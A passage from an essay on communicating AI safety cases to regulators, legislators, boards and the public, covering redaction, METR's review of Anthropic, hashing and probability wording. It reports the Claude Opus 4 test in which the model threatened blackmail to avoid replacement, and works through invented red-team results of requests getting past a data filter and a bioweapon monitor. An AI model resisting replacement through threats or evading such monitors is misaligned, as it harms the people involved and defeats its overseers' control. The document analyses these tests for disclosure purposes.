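An approved case then governs how the plant runs. The licence requires the operator to identify the limits within which the plant is safe and to stay inside them. If an argument assumes that a pump is available, the operator may not run the reactor without it. The operator must assess changes before making them and review the whole case periodically, with a major review at least every ten years. For the browsing feature, the equivalent would be a rule that nobody may turn memory on until someone has reassessed the argument that assumes it is off. AI developers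 could adopt this practice without waiting for a law by turning every assumption in the scope into a limit and naming someone responsible for it.

ONR also has numerical targets to judge the answer against. For accidents that could kill 100 people or more, its guidance sets an annual probability of one in 100,000 as the basic level that a site should meet, and one in ten million as the objective. Between the two, the operator has to show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. SB 53 specifies how many deaths make a risk catastrophic, but not how unlikely those deaths must be. The EU code leaves developers to define acceptable risk and justify their definition.

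AI regulators also cannot refuse a licence as a nuclear regulator can, because none of the filings in the table needs approval before a model's release. A legislature could create a licence, or choose a probability, in a single session, but it could not give a new AI regulator the equivalent of nuclear inspectors' long experience of how reactors fail.

A writer filing an AI case should therefore supply some of what the regulator doesn't have. The writer can propose a threshold and justify it, so that officials have something specific to dispute, and can also suggest which of the company's assumptions regulators should monitor, and how.

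### What legislators have to decide

Legislators seldom vote on a single AI model, but they decide who has the power to block its release. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports a finding by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that British regulators currently have no power to test AI systems before release or to stop dangerous ones from being released. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) adds that many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates their work.

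A second committee took up the problem in October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes its first hearing. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the committee immediately questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about that testimony. The AI Security Institute and government officials appeared last. Anyone preparing a company witness for such a hearing should assume that a former colleague will speak first, and check that the company's statement contains nothing that person could show to be inaccurate.

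The result was the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, which lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Two of them are the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of independent verification. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* sets out what the committee wants instead:

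- Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access.
- They would need a safety assessment, open to independent scrutiny, before deployment.
- A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.
- A new regulator could demand verification, pause risky training or testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service.

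These recommendations would have no force unless Parliament passed a bill. Developers had told the MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but the committee also heard that each company sets its own threshold for "unsafe" and judges for itself whether its models meet it. A developer's assurance to a legislator is therefore of little use without the threshold, because two companies could truthfully give the same assurance about models with very different risks.

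Under the committee's proposal, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk the country should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This would let the institute keep working with companies that might share less with a body able to punish them. But the regulator would have the power to stop a release without much of the expertise needed to know when to use it. It would need its own staff who could read a safety case, or a right to the institute's help within days.

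The committee also thinks that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, how to challenge them, and who acts when someone breaches them. Those points make a good outline for a one-page note to a legislator. With invented findings, the note might read:

> You are deciding whether someone outside the company must check a developer's safety claims before a high-risk model goes on sale. At present the developer sets the safety limit and decides whether the model meets it, and no UK authority can delay the release. We read the safety documents for 12 recent models. For nine of them, nobody outside the company had repeated the main test. They may be safe, but Parliament has only the companies' claims to rely on. Developers object that checks would delay useful products and that few people are qualified to do them. We think a check would take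 four to eight weeks. We don't know whether checks would have prevented any harm so far.

The note doesn't name the tests or explain how they work. The writer should have a longer document ready for any legislator who asks for those details. *Trust but Verify* uses a similar method at greater length. Its first part explains the logic of the law to general readers, the introduction to each later chapter gives that chapter's whole argument, and the rest is reference material for people who have to carry out the law.

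Legislators also need to know early on where experts disagree. In October, the House of Commons Library, which briefs MPs of every party, published an introduction called *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). It begins with a plain definition and soon adds that people disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. An MP who has read only that far is better prepared for a hearing than one who has read a longer, confident briefing from one side.

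### A sentence that the Prime Minister read aloud

Politicians often quote passages from a document without the rest of the text. On 30 November 2026, Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the risks of companies using AI to improve AI. Burnham replied by reading out what he called two key passages from a letter he had received from the AI Security Institute the day before. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

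In one passage, the institute stated that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It began the next sentence with "How far this goes is highly uncertain", referring to whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. Because the institute put the finding and the doubt next to each other, MPs heard both.

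10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the press release about the same session, quotes Burnham describing AI as advancing "towards systems that could build themselves without human control" and the world as approaching "a dangerous tipping point". Neither statement strictly contradicts the letter, and Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But neither tells readers that the government's own experts considered the outcome highly uncertain.

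A writer can't control a politician's press release, but can make a finding harder to quote misleadingly by putting the uncertainty in the same sentence. If the report says "AI is speeding up AI development, but nobody knows whether it could ever do the work without people," someone would have to cut the second half deliberately. The writer can also offer a short summary for quotation, since the politician's staff will otherwise write their own.

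### One set of test results, two views

Test scores are particularly easy for readers without technical training to misread, because a number looks complete on its own. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that collects reported test results for AI models and shows the same record in a research view and a policy view. Alongside the results, the tool shows whether the test was reported in enough detail to reproduce, how complete the documentation is, who ran the test, and whether the score is comparable with others.

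To design it, they reviewed 52 papers on evaluation and interviewed 12 technical evaluators, AI engineers and people in policy from nine organisations, between February and April 2026. (The paper's opening summary gives the number of interviews as 10.) They asked which pieces of information each person couldn't work without and which were merely useful. Ten interviewees, including P1 to P5, who appear to be the policy participants, raised or discussed the loss of detail when a report reduces a test to a model, a name and a score. So the policy readers, too, wanted to be able to find out what a number referred to.

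One example in the paper is the statement that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems. In the tool, a reader can trace the score to the company that reported it, then to the version of the test, MATH-500, and then to the accuracy measure. The version may matter to a policy reader only once a second company reports a lower score on a harder version.

Reuel and colleagues then applied the tool to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the distinct combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For results that both a developer and an outsider reported, the developers supplied none of these details and the outsiders supplied 16.6%. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party reported any result. When several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's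 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

Scores can differ without anyone being dishonest, because changing the instructions or settings can change a result. But the figures support the business committee's concern about verification, since usually nobody else has obtained the same score. The interviews are weaker evidence, because a dozen people can suggest what to put in a policy view but can't show that legislators would make better decisions with it. People who work in policy also know more about AI than most of the politicians they advise.

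Someone citing a score to a legislator can still apply the idea in two sentences. For the biological weapons monitor, they might say, "The company's monitor blocked 94% of test requests for help with a biological weapon. The company ran the test itself, in English only, and nobody else has repeated it." The technical version would give the same 94% and add the test requests, the settings and the monitor's version number.

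## Publishing a version when some evidence must stay secret

A technical reader may want the monitor's test requests and settings, but the developer can't publish them. The requests ask for help with a biological weapon, and describing the ones that got through would teach people how to get past the monitor. The public version has to leave this material out, so its readers need to know what is missing and how much the conclusion depends on it.

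### Deriving the public version

The writer should start from the finished confidential version, so that both versions keep the same claims and labels.

1. Sort the evidence that may have to stay secret by reason: misuse, security, privacy or commercial harm. Publish anything that fits none of these. Embarrassment is not a reason.
2. Remove the smallest part that solves the problem. A range can often replace an exact figure, and a job title can replace a name.
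3. Mark each removal where it occurs, with the reason, the rough length and the label of the claim that the evidence supports.
4. Reread the public version as if the removed evidence did not exist. Next to the conclusion, say whether it would still hold.
5. Ask someone who has read both versions, and wrote neither, whether the public one gives the same impression of the risk.

The monitor test contains something to remove for each reason:

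| Reason | What the developer removes | What it can still publish | When it could publish the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The 1,000 test requests | Their number, language and general subject | Probably never |
| Security | How 60 requests got past the monitor | That most of them used the same disguise | After fixing the monitor |
| Privacy | The names of the people who wrote the requests | Their qualifications and who employed them | If they agree |
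| Commercial | How the company trained the monitor | Whether the training included similar requests, which would make the test too easy | After a fixed period, such as a year |

The last column is the main reason for sorting. Most commercial secrets lose their value within a few years, while instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous. Companies may also be tempted to describe a commercial secret as a safety risk, because the public accepts that reason more easily. If both reasons apply, the writer should give both.

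The public version could open with the same result as the regulator's filing (940 of 1,000 requests blocked, all in English) and then add, with an invented conclusion:

> Most of the 60 requests that got through used the same disguise. For security, we have removed a paragraph describing it, which we will publish once we have fixed the monitor. We conclude that the monitor would stop most people with no training in biology. This conclusion depends on the removed paragraph, because we think few of them would come up with the disguise. One outside assessor has read the paragraph and agrees.

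When the conclusion doesn't depend on the missing material, the note on redactions can be very short. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a member of its staff, answered a reader's question by listing what METR had redacted: details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. None of it had affected the conclusions. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR said in one sentence that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

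An outsider can also check the redactions. METR found that those in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report were justified on balance and accurately marked. But redaction marks show only what was removed from a draft. The section that METR assessed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had no marked redactions, yet it relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see. The writer should therefore also list any important evidence that was never in the draft.

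### Checking the evidence or trusting someone who has

A biologist who could read the missing paragraph might accept every test result and still reject the conclusion, because she thinks the disguise is obvious. Without it, she can only ask whether the assessor knows enough biology, who pays for the work, and whether the assessor has judged similar questions correctly before.

Good answers give the reader a reason to believe the conclusion, but she still can't correct it. If the assessor misjudged how obvious the disguise was, nobody outside the company could tell. A report that relies on an assessor should therefore say so, and give more detail than usual about what the assessor saw and was unsure about.

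### METR's report on research at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 report asked whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of its access in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances. It also interviewed about 15 key people. Anthropic declined to share a small amount of relevant information, even in confidence, because it considered the information too sensitive.

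METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The best public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Scores on this index rose an estimated 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

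The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that members of METR's team disagreed with each other.

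The public version also includes employees' own estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. These figures came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR found such reports hard to interpret. The gap between a 12-fold increase in productivity and a doubling of progress suggests that people overestimate the effect, or that faster individual work does not speed up the whole company as much.

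### What METR could say about the redactions

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic removed most of the key evidence.

METR disclosed this in a statement at the top of the public version. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint, also describes a table showing which key evidence METR could discuss and which it couldn't. Together, the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to the conclusions. Some descriptions are vague because clear ones would have revealed the secret.

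METR still said that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for such important questions. Much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't examine it or compare it with evidence from other companies.

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it published only the arguments it was allowed to make, and that its full case is stronger. Mowshowitz may be right about how much the hidden evidence influenced METR. But that evidence is a weaker reason for the public to be more confident, because METR described much of it as ambiguous and readers can't assume that redacted material contains proof.

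When some evidence must stay secret, disagreement among the people who have seen it is one of the few things that can help outsiders judge it. An assessor should say how many of its team rejected the main estimate, what figure they preferred and, as far as confidentiality permits, why. METR did list the main ways its estimate could be wrong. It might have overestimated the acceleration because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. It might have underestimated the acceleration if recent signs of still faster growth turn out to be real.

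### Anthropic's defence

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. In the post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he wrote that METR had reached its conclusions completely independently and that many of them matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic had made them because details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He thought redacting the details was the right decision but said the company was still weighing it.

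The second reason is serious. If a training method explained much of the speedup, publishing it could help every competitor move faster. But both reasons support the same redactions, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have removed less if safety had been its only concern. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, which gave it more reason than usual to protect commercial secrets. Anthropic could have removed some of this doubt, while revealing little more, by marking each redaction with its reason and letting METR say whether it agreed.

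McCandlish's argument is also about what rivals would do with the information, so it doesn't justify withholding the information from officials who could protect it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators with expert help could then question METR's interpretation in a closed session. The public would still have to trust somebody, but it would no longer depend on one assessor that needs the company's cooperation for its next project.

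### The public and private August reports

METR also compared two versions of a report that Anthropic had written itself. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and includes unflattering material. For instance, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its safety classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It also kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

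Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. After reading the public report, the private one and other confidential data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL.

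Readers could not have established from the public documents that the public account was too low; only someone who had read the confidential evidence could. Anthropic's August statement compared its research with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR's main estimate compared progress in October with progress in an earlier period. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for between half and all of the increase. Without AI, progress would be between 1 and 1.5 times the old rate, so AI is making it between 1.3 and 2 times as fast. Most of that range is consistent with "not twice as fast".

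The difference matters because Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to the speed of research. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish did not address the finding about the August report in his post, but he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood under the policy.

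Outside review came late for anyone relying on the public version. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August document. METR's *Updates* lists its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, about twelve weeks after Anthropic published the report. A public version may lead readers to underestimate the risk, even when every sentence in it is true, if the most alarming evidence was also the most secret. The fifth step of the procedure is meant to catch such an understatement before publication.

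### The blackmail test

Publishing the evidence doesn't guarantee that people will understand the finding. Anthropic's 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, described a test involving a fictional company. The model had access to emails showing that a newer system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, a Fortune newsletter reposted by Today Headline, explains that the testers designed the scenario to force a choice between accepting deactivation and resorting to manipulation. When they prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it often threatened to expose the affair.

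Headlines said that the model "resorted to blackmail" and "will scheme". Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes another, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and notes that someone mentioned the finding in Congress. Most of the coverage did not make clear that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. Transformer's article discusses this loss of context, but it also seems to have merged the system card's test with a later study, because it dates the test to May but describes several models.

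David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, drew the opposite conclusion, that researchers can easily steer a model to produce a headline. This also goes too far. A contrived test can't show how often a model would choose blackmail in ordinary use, but it can show that the model is capable of it when it has few other options, which is useful to know before giving it access to a company's email. Aengus Lynch, lead author of Anthropic's blackmail study, told Transformer that he had wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risks. People are especially likely to repeat the results of a demonstration designed to shock without describing the test conditions.

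The system card could have included a sentence for journalists to copy: "In an invented scenario where it had to choose between blackmail and being replaced, Claude Opus 4 often chose blackmail." Next to that sentence, it could have included a comparison, such as how often the model made threats when nobody planned to replace it. The UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests of this kind in July 2025 for lacking such control conditions.

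The Fortune newsletter said the backlash might lead other companies to disclose less. A company might now want to leave such a test out of its public report and call the omission a precaution against misunderstanding. That reason isn't one of the four, and accepting it would let a company withhold almost any bad result.

### Proving which system somebody tested

Readers who can't see the evidence can sometimes verify facts about it. The simplest method uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The string therefore works as a fingerprint that reveals almost nothing about the file. A developer could use it like this:

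1. Before the test, it publishes dated fingerprints of the model, the safeguards' settings and the test questions.
2. The assessor calculates the fingerprints again from the files it receives, runs the test, and signs a record of the fingerprints and the result.
3. After release, an inspector with access to the company's computers calculates the fingerprint of the model that customers are using and compares it with the record.

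If the file is short or easy to guess, the developer has to add a long string of random characters before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise an outsider could calculate fingerprints for likely versions until one matched.

Customers can't do the third step because the model runs on the AI company's machines. Some processors can sign a statement identifying the software they have loaded, and a customer's computer can check the signature. The customer then has to trust the maker of the processor instead of the AI company. The AI company could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a model with a certain fingerprint produced a certain score, without revealing the model. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the test.

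A matching fingerprint proves that two files are identical, but most readers want to know more than that. Compressing a model to reduce running costs changes its fingerprint, even if its behaviour hardly changes. New instructions can change the model's behaviour a great deal without affecting the fingerprint, so the record also has to cover instructions and other settings.

Published fingerprints could have helped readers of METR's November report identify the unreleased models it covered. According to The Indian Express, METR called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, codenames that Anthropic had supplied and that differ from its internal ones. With fingerprints, Anthropic could later prove which of its released models, if any, was Model 3. But fingerprints would not have shown whether AI caused the acceleration, since METR's answer depended on interviews, surveys and its own judgement.

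A genuine record also can't show that the test was a good one, or that the developer reported every attempt. Suppose a model passes a safety test on only 20% of attempts. If the developer runs the test ten times, the model has about an 89% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the record of that pass would be authentic. The developer can reduce this doubt by announcing the number of runs in advance and including the previous record's fingerprint in each new record, so that a missing run leaves a visible break. But the developer could still run the test privately before starting the log, and only someone with access to the company's computing records would have much chance of finding out.

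## Stating one red-team finding to four readers: a worked example

A developer can prove which test it ran and still give readers the wrong idea of the result. What readers believe can depend on whether the writer reports a count or a percentage, what a safeguard stopped or what it let through, and a number or a phrase such as "very unlikely". An invented finding about the browsing feature shows how to make these choices for a technical reviewer, a board, a regulator and the public.

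### The finding

In December, the company launched version 4.2 for its 300 business customers but held back web browsing until the outgoing filter had been tested. From 5 to 9 January, its red team tried 2,000 times to get a pasted document past the filter. The filter failed four times, and each time at least a page of invented confidential text reached an outside address. Only the people repairing the filter need to know how the attempts worked.

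Before writing for anyone, the writer fills in a sheet with the five things that every version must share:

| Item | What every version must convey |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filter is not yet good enough, so browsing should stay off |
| Scope | Version 4.2, default settings, English pages, 2,000 attempts that the testers scripted in advance |
| Residual risk | With browsing on, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have roughly a 1 in 10 chance of getting out a page or more of a customer's text, and could do better by adapting |
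| Strongest objection | The testers knew the filter's rules, so real attackers might do worse |
| Conditions for reversal | A repaired filter stops 2,000 new attempts, and outside testers who are free to adapt fail for ten days |

The safety team had said in December that it would support browsing only if the filter stopped every attempt in these tests. The filter missed four, so the team does not support browsing under that condition. It is harder to explain how serious the four failures are.

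### What four failures in 2,000 can show

The filter failed in 4 of 2,000 attempts, or 0.2%. Its true failure rate against attempts like these may be higher or lower, because another 2,000 attempts would probably produce a different number of failures. An exact 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range for the true rate of about 0.05% to 0.51%, or roughly a quarter of the measured rate to two and a half times it. If the true rate were at the top of that range, a test of this size would produce four or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the bottom, the test would produce four or more only 2.5% of the time.

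Attackers rarely stop after one attempt. Suppose the company plans to suspend browsing on a customer's account after 50 blocked attempts, which gives an attacker about 50 attempts per customer. If every attempt has the same chance p of getting past the filter, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

With p at 0.2%, the chance is about 9.5%. The ends of the interval give 2.7% and 22.6%. An attacker who made 50 attempts against each of the 300 customers would get text from about 29 of them (range 8 to 68), which is more than most people would guess from hearing "0.2%".

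The formula is correct only if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but a real attacker notices which attempts come closest and makes more like them. Suppose the testers had made 20 groups of 100 similar attempts, and all four failures had come from one group. The failure rate in that group would be 4%, and an attacker who used only that kind of attempt would have about an 87% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts. If the failures were randomly distributed, all four would fall in the same group only about once in 8,500 tests, so a reviewer who saw that pattern would suspect a shared cause.

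In the invented test, the four failures came from four different groups. That makes a single large weakness less likely, but it doesn't show how often an adaptive attacker would succeed. A lack of independence between attempts can also help the defender, because if the filter always returns the same result for the same attempt, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed one.

The interval accounts only for chance variation within this test. No calculation from these 2,000 attempts can account for the possibility that the testers tried the wrong things.

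If the filter had stopped all 2,000 attempts, the same method would have given an interval from 0 to about 0.18%. At the upper end, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds would still be 8.8%, almost as high as the estimate based on four failures. Lowering the upper end to 0.01% would take about 37,000 attempts without a failure. This is why the conditions for turning browsing on include a test by outsiders who can adapt, as well as 2,000 new attempts.

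### How readers interpret probability words

A writer might want to replace all these figures with a phrase such as "very unlikely". The most extensive experiments on how readers interpret such phrases concern those used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%.

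Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probabilities the panel intended. Some volunteers saw only phrases such as "very unlikely", and some could also open the panel's table of definitions. Across these two groups, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the highest value the panel intended. Others saw a numerical range next to the phrase in every sentence, and their median was 17%. The ranges reduced the share of estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%.

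The gap was much smaller for "very likely", with medians of 86% without ranges and 90% with them. *Never Say “Not”* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the same data and found that negative phrases produced estimates closer to the middle of the scale and less agreement between readers. Some sentences contained double negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not" become more frequent, and the reanalysis could not show how much of the effect came from these.

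*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study that found the same general pattern outside the United States. The study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, and in all 25 samples people interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel meant. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. Even so, Verma, Howgego and Padma report that only about 40% of people who saw the numbers gave matching percentages. Budescu told them that some participants may have let their own views of the climate influence their answers. Readers with strong opinions about AI could easily do the same.

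Budescu recommends printing a range next to the phrase every time, and narrowing the range when the evidence allows. Readers seem to notice the width, since those who saw narrower ranges in the 2009 experiment also gave narrower estimates. He also recommends redefining the phrases to match how people ordinarily use them. A company that writes its own definitions can test them on a few dozen readers before publishing anything.

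Even readers who know the definitions can get the wrong impression of the filter. On the panel's scale, a 0.2% chance is "exceptionally unlikely" and a 9.5% chance is "very unlikely", so a writer could correctly apply either phrase to a filter that isn't safe enough to use.

### "Very low but not negligible"

The best-known verbal estimate in AI safety reports has the same weakness. In its introduction and overview, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible" without giving a number or a time period. A nuclear inspector might take "very low" to mean one in ten million per year, while someone used to the climate panel's phrases might take it to mean anything below 10%. Both readings are reasonable, but the upper end of the second is a million times higher than the first.

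The wording also varies. The introduction argues that the model "does not pose a significant risk" of this kind, and a later section calls the overall risk "very low". Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on earlier models called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and the post *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* called it "very low, but not fully negligible". "Not completely negligible" suggests a risk that one could almost ignore, whereas "not negligible" suggests one that deserves attention. A reader comparing the 2025 and 2026 reports can't tell from these phrases whether Anthropic thought the risk had grown or had only reworded the sentence.

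METR (2026) repeated Anthropic's phrase in its review, which may have reassured readers more than METR intended. Teigen (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, describes experiments by Mislavsky and Gaertig in which two advisers gave the same forecast about a share price. People accepted the advisers' range when both put the chance of a rise at 30% to 39%, but when both called a rise "rather unlikely", people's estimates moved down towards "quite unlikely". Readers who see the same reassuring phrase from a developer and its reviewer may likewise conclude that the risk is lower than either meant.

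None of these experiments tested the phrase "very low but not negligible". The climate studies imply that readers would overestimate a very low risk, while the share-price experiments imply that a second opinion would make them lower their estimates. The sizes of these opposing effects are unknown, so a writer can't correct for them by choosing a better adjective.

An author who calls a risk "very low" must have some idea of what probability would be too high for that description. Authors usually leave out a number because nobody can calculate the risk, but they can still publish that probability as a limit. For example, Anthropic could have written (the figure here is invented), "We think the chance that Opus 4.6's own actions will lead to a catastrophe in the next 12 months is below 1 in 1,000. This is a judgement, and we could not defend a lower figure." Reviewers could then say whether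 they accept the limit, and a board could compare it with the limit in next year's report.

### Counts, percentages and framing

The wording of a risk figure can change a reader's decision. In a study published in 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When a colleague had estimated that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% refused to discharge him. When the colleague had estimated that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit violence, 41% refused. The risk was the same, but the count probably made it easier to picture a violent patient.

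In their classic 1981 experiment on gains and losses, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one programme would certainly save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When told that 400 people would certainly die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. Wording without numbers can have a similar effect. People tend to recommend a treatment with "some possibility" of success over one whose success is "quite uncertain", even when they judge the chances to be equal.

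"The filter stopped 99.8% of attempts" gives a percentage of successes, while "the filter let through 4 of 2,000 attempts" gives a count of failures. A writer who gave the board the first statement and the regulator the second could leave them with very different impressions of the same test.

No format is neutral, so the writer should use the same one for everyone. I would use the count of failures, since the decision depends on what got through, and always give the total with it. "Four leaks" sounds worse than "4 of 2,000", and "1 in 500" doesn't show how small the test was. The writer can add a percentage for readers who need to compare the result with other tests.

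### One confidence figure for a whole safety case

A writer might also want to give the board one figure for the whole argument, such as "we are 90% confident that the system is safe". Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate such figures from the reviewers' confidence in each piece of evidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of these methods for NASA. When they made small changes to the proposers' own examples, nine of the methods gave implausible results. For the other three, they found no worked example they could reproduce or usefully adapt.

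One technique scores how well the evidence supports the top claim, from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and got 0.801. They then replaced the evidence on one hazard with evidence that engineers had not dealt with that hazard. The score fell only to 0.765, and the argument was still acceptable by the technique's standard, because good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the evidence about this one.

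Next, they relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard. The score dropped from 0.765 to 0.079, although the system and the evidence about it had not changed. A developer using this technique could make its system look much safer by dividing its hazards into smaller ones.

Another technique calculated 89.5% confidence that the system was safe, based on 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence that the list was complete to 0.1%, the result was still 86.4%. Nobody who thought the list was almost certainly incomplete would be that confident in the system.

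They also point out that few of the proposers explain how to use the result. A director told that confidence is 80% can't tell whether that is plenty, barely enough or far too little.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* with a method that they think avoids these problems. Reviewers first judge whether the argument is logically sound and deal with every serious doubt about it, and they calculate confidence only if the argument passes. An argument with strong evidence against one of its claims would fail at the first stage, so reviewers would not calculate a score of 0.765 for it.

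For the list of hazards, they multiply confidence in the rest of the argument (90%) by confidence that the list is complete. If confidence in the list is 85%, the result is 76.5%. Reviewers who were only 0.1% confident in the list would reject the argument, though the calculation would still give about 0.09%.

The reply is less convincing about relabelling. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that example contrived, because claims usually divide into natural parts and confidence in each part should fall when engineers divide the evidence. Confidence should fall if ten claims share the results of one set of tests, but it may not need to if each hazard has its own complete proof, as in the NASA example.

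In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, most of the protection comes from the judgement that the argument is sound, and the confidence figure helps to find its weaker parts or compare two arguments. They have also stopped recommending their earlier method for general use, because it multiplied the confidence in every claim and so gave larger arguments lower scores. They accept that few practitioners surveyed have shown much enthusiasm for such figures. Bloomfield and Rushby had already argued in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case. They recommended that evaluators finish with a written statement of how they understand the system, what they think of the case and what they have decided.

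Graydon and Holloway wanted evidence that a technique gives similar results when different people use it, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Until a technique has that evidence, its result shouldn't decide whether a system is safe enough. A rough confidence figure can still show a board what depends on the argument being right. Bloomfield and Rushby give this formula, in which P is the probability that the argument is correct:

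overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

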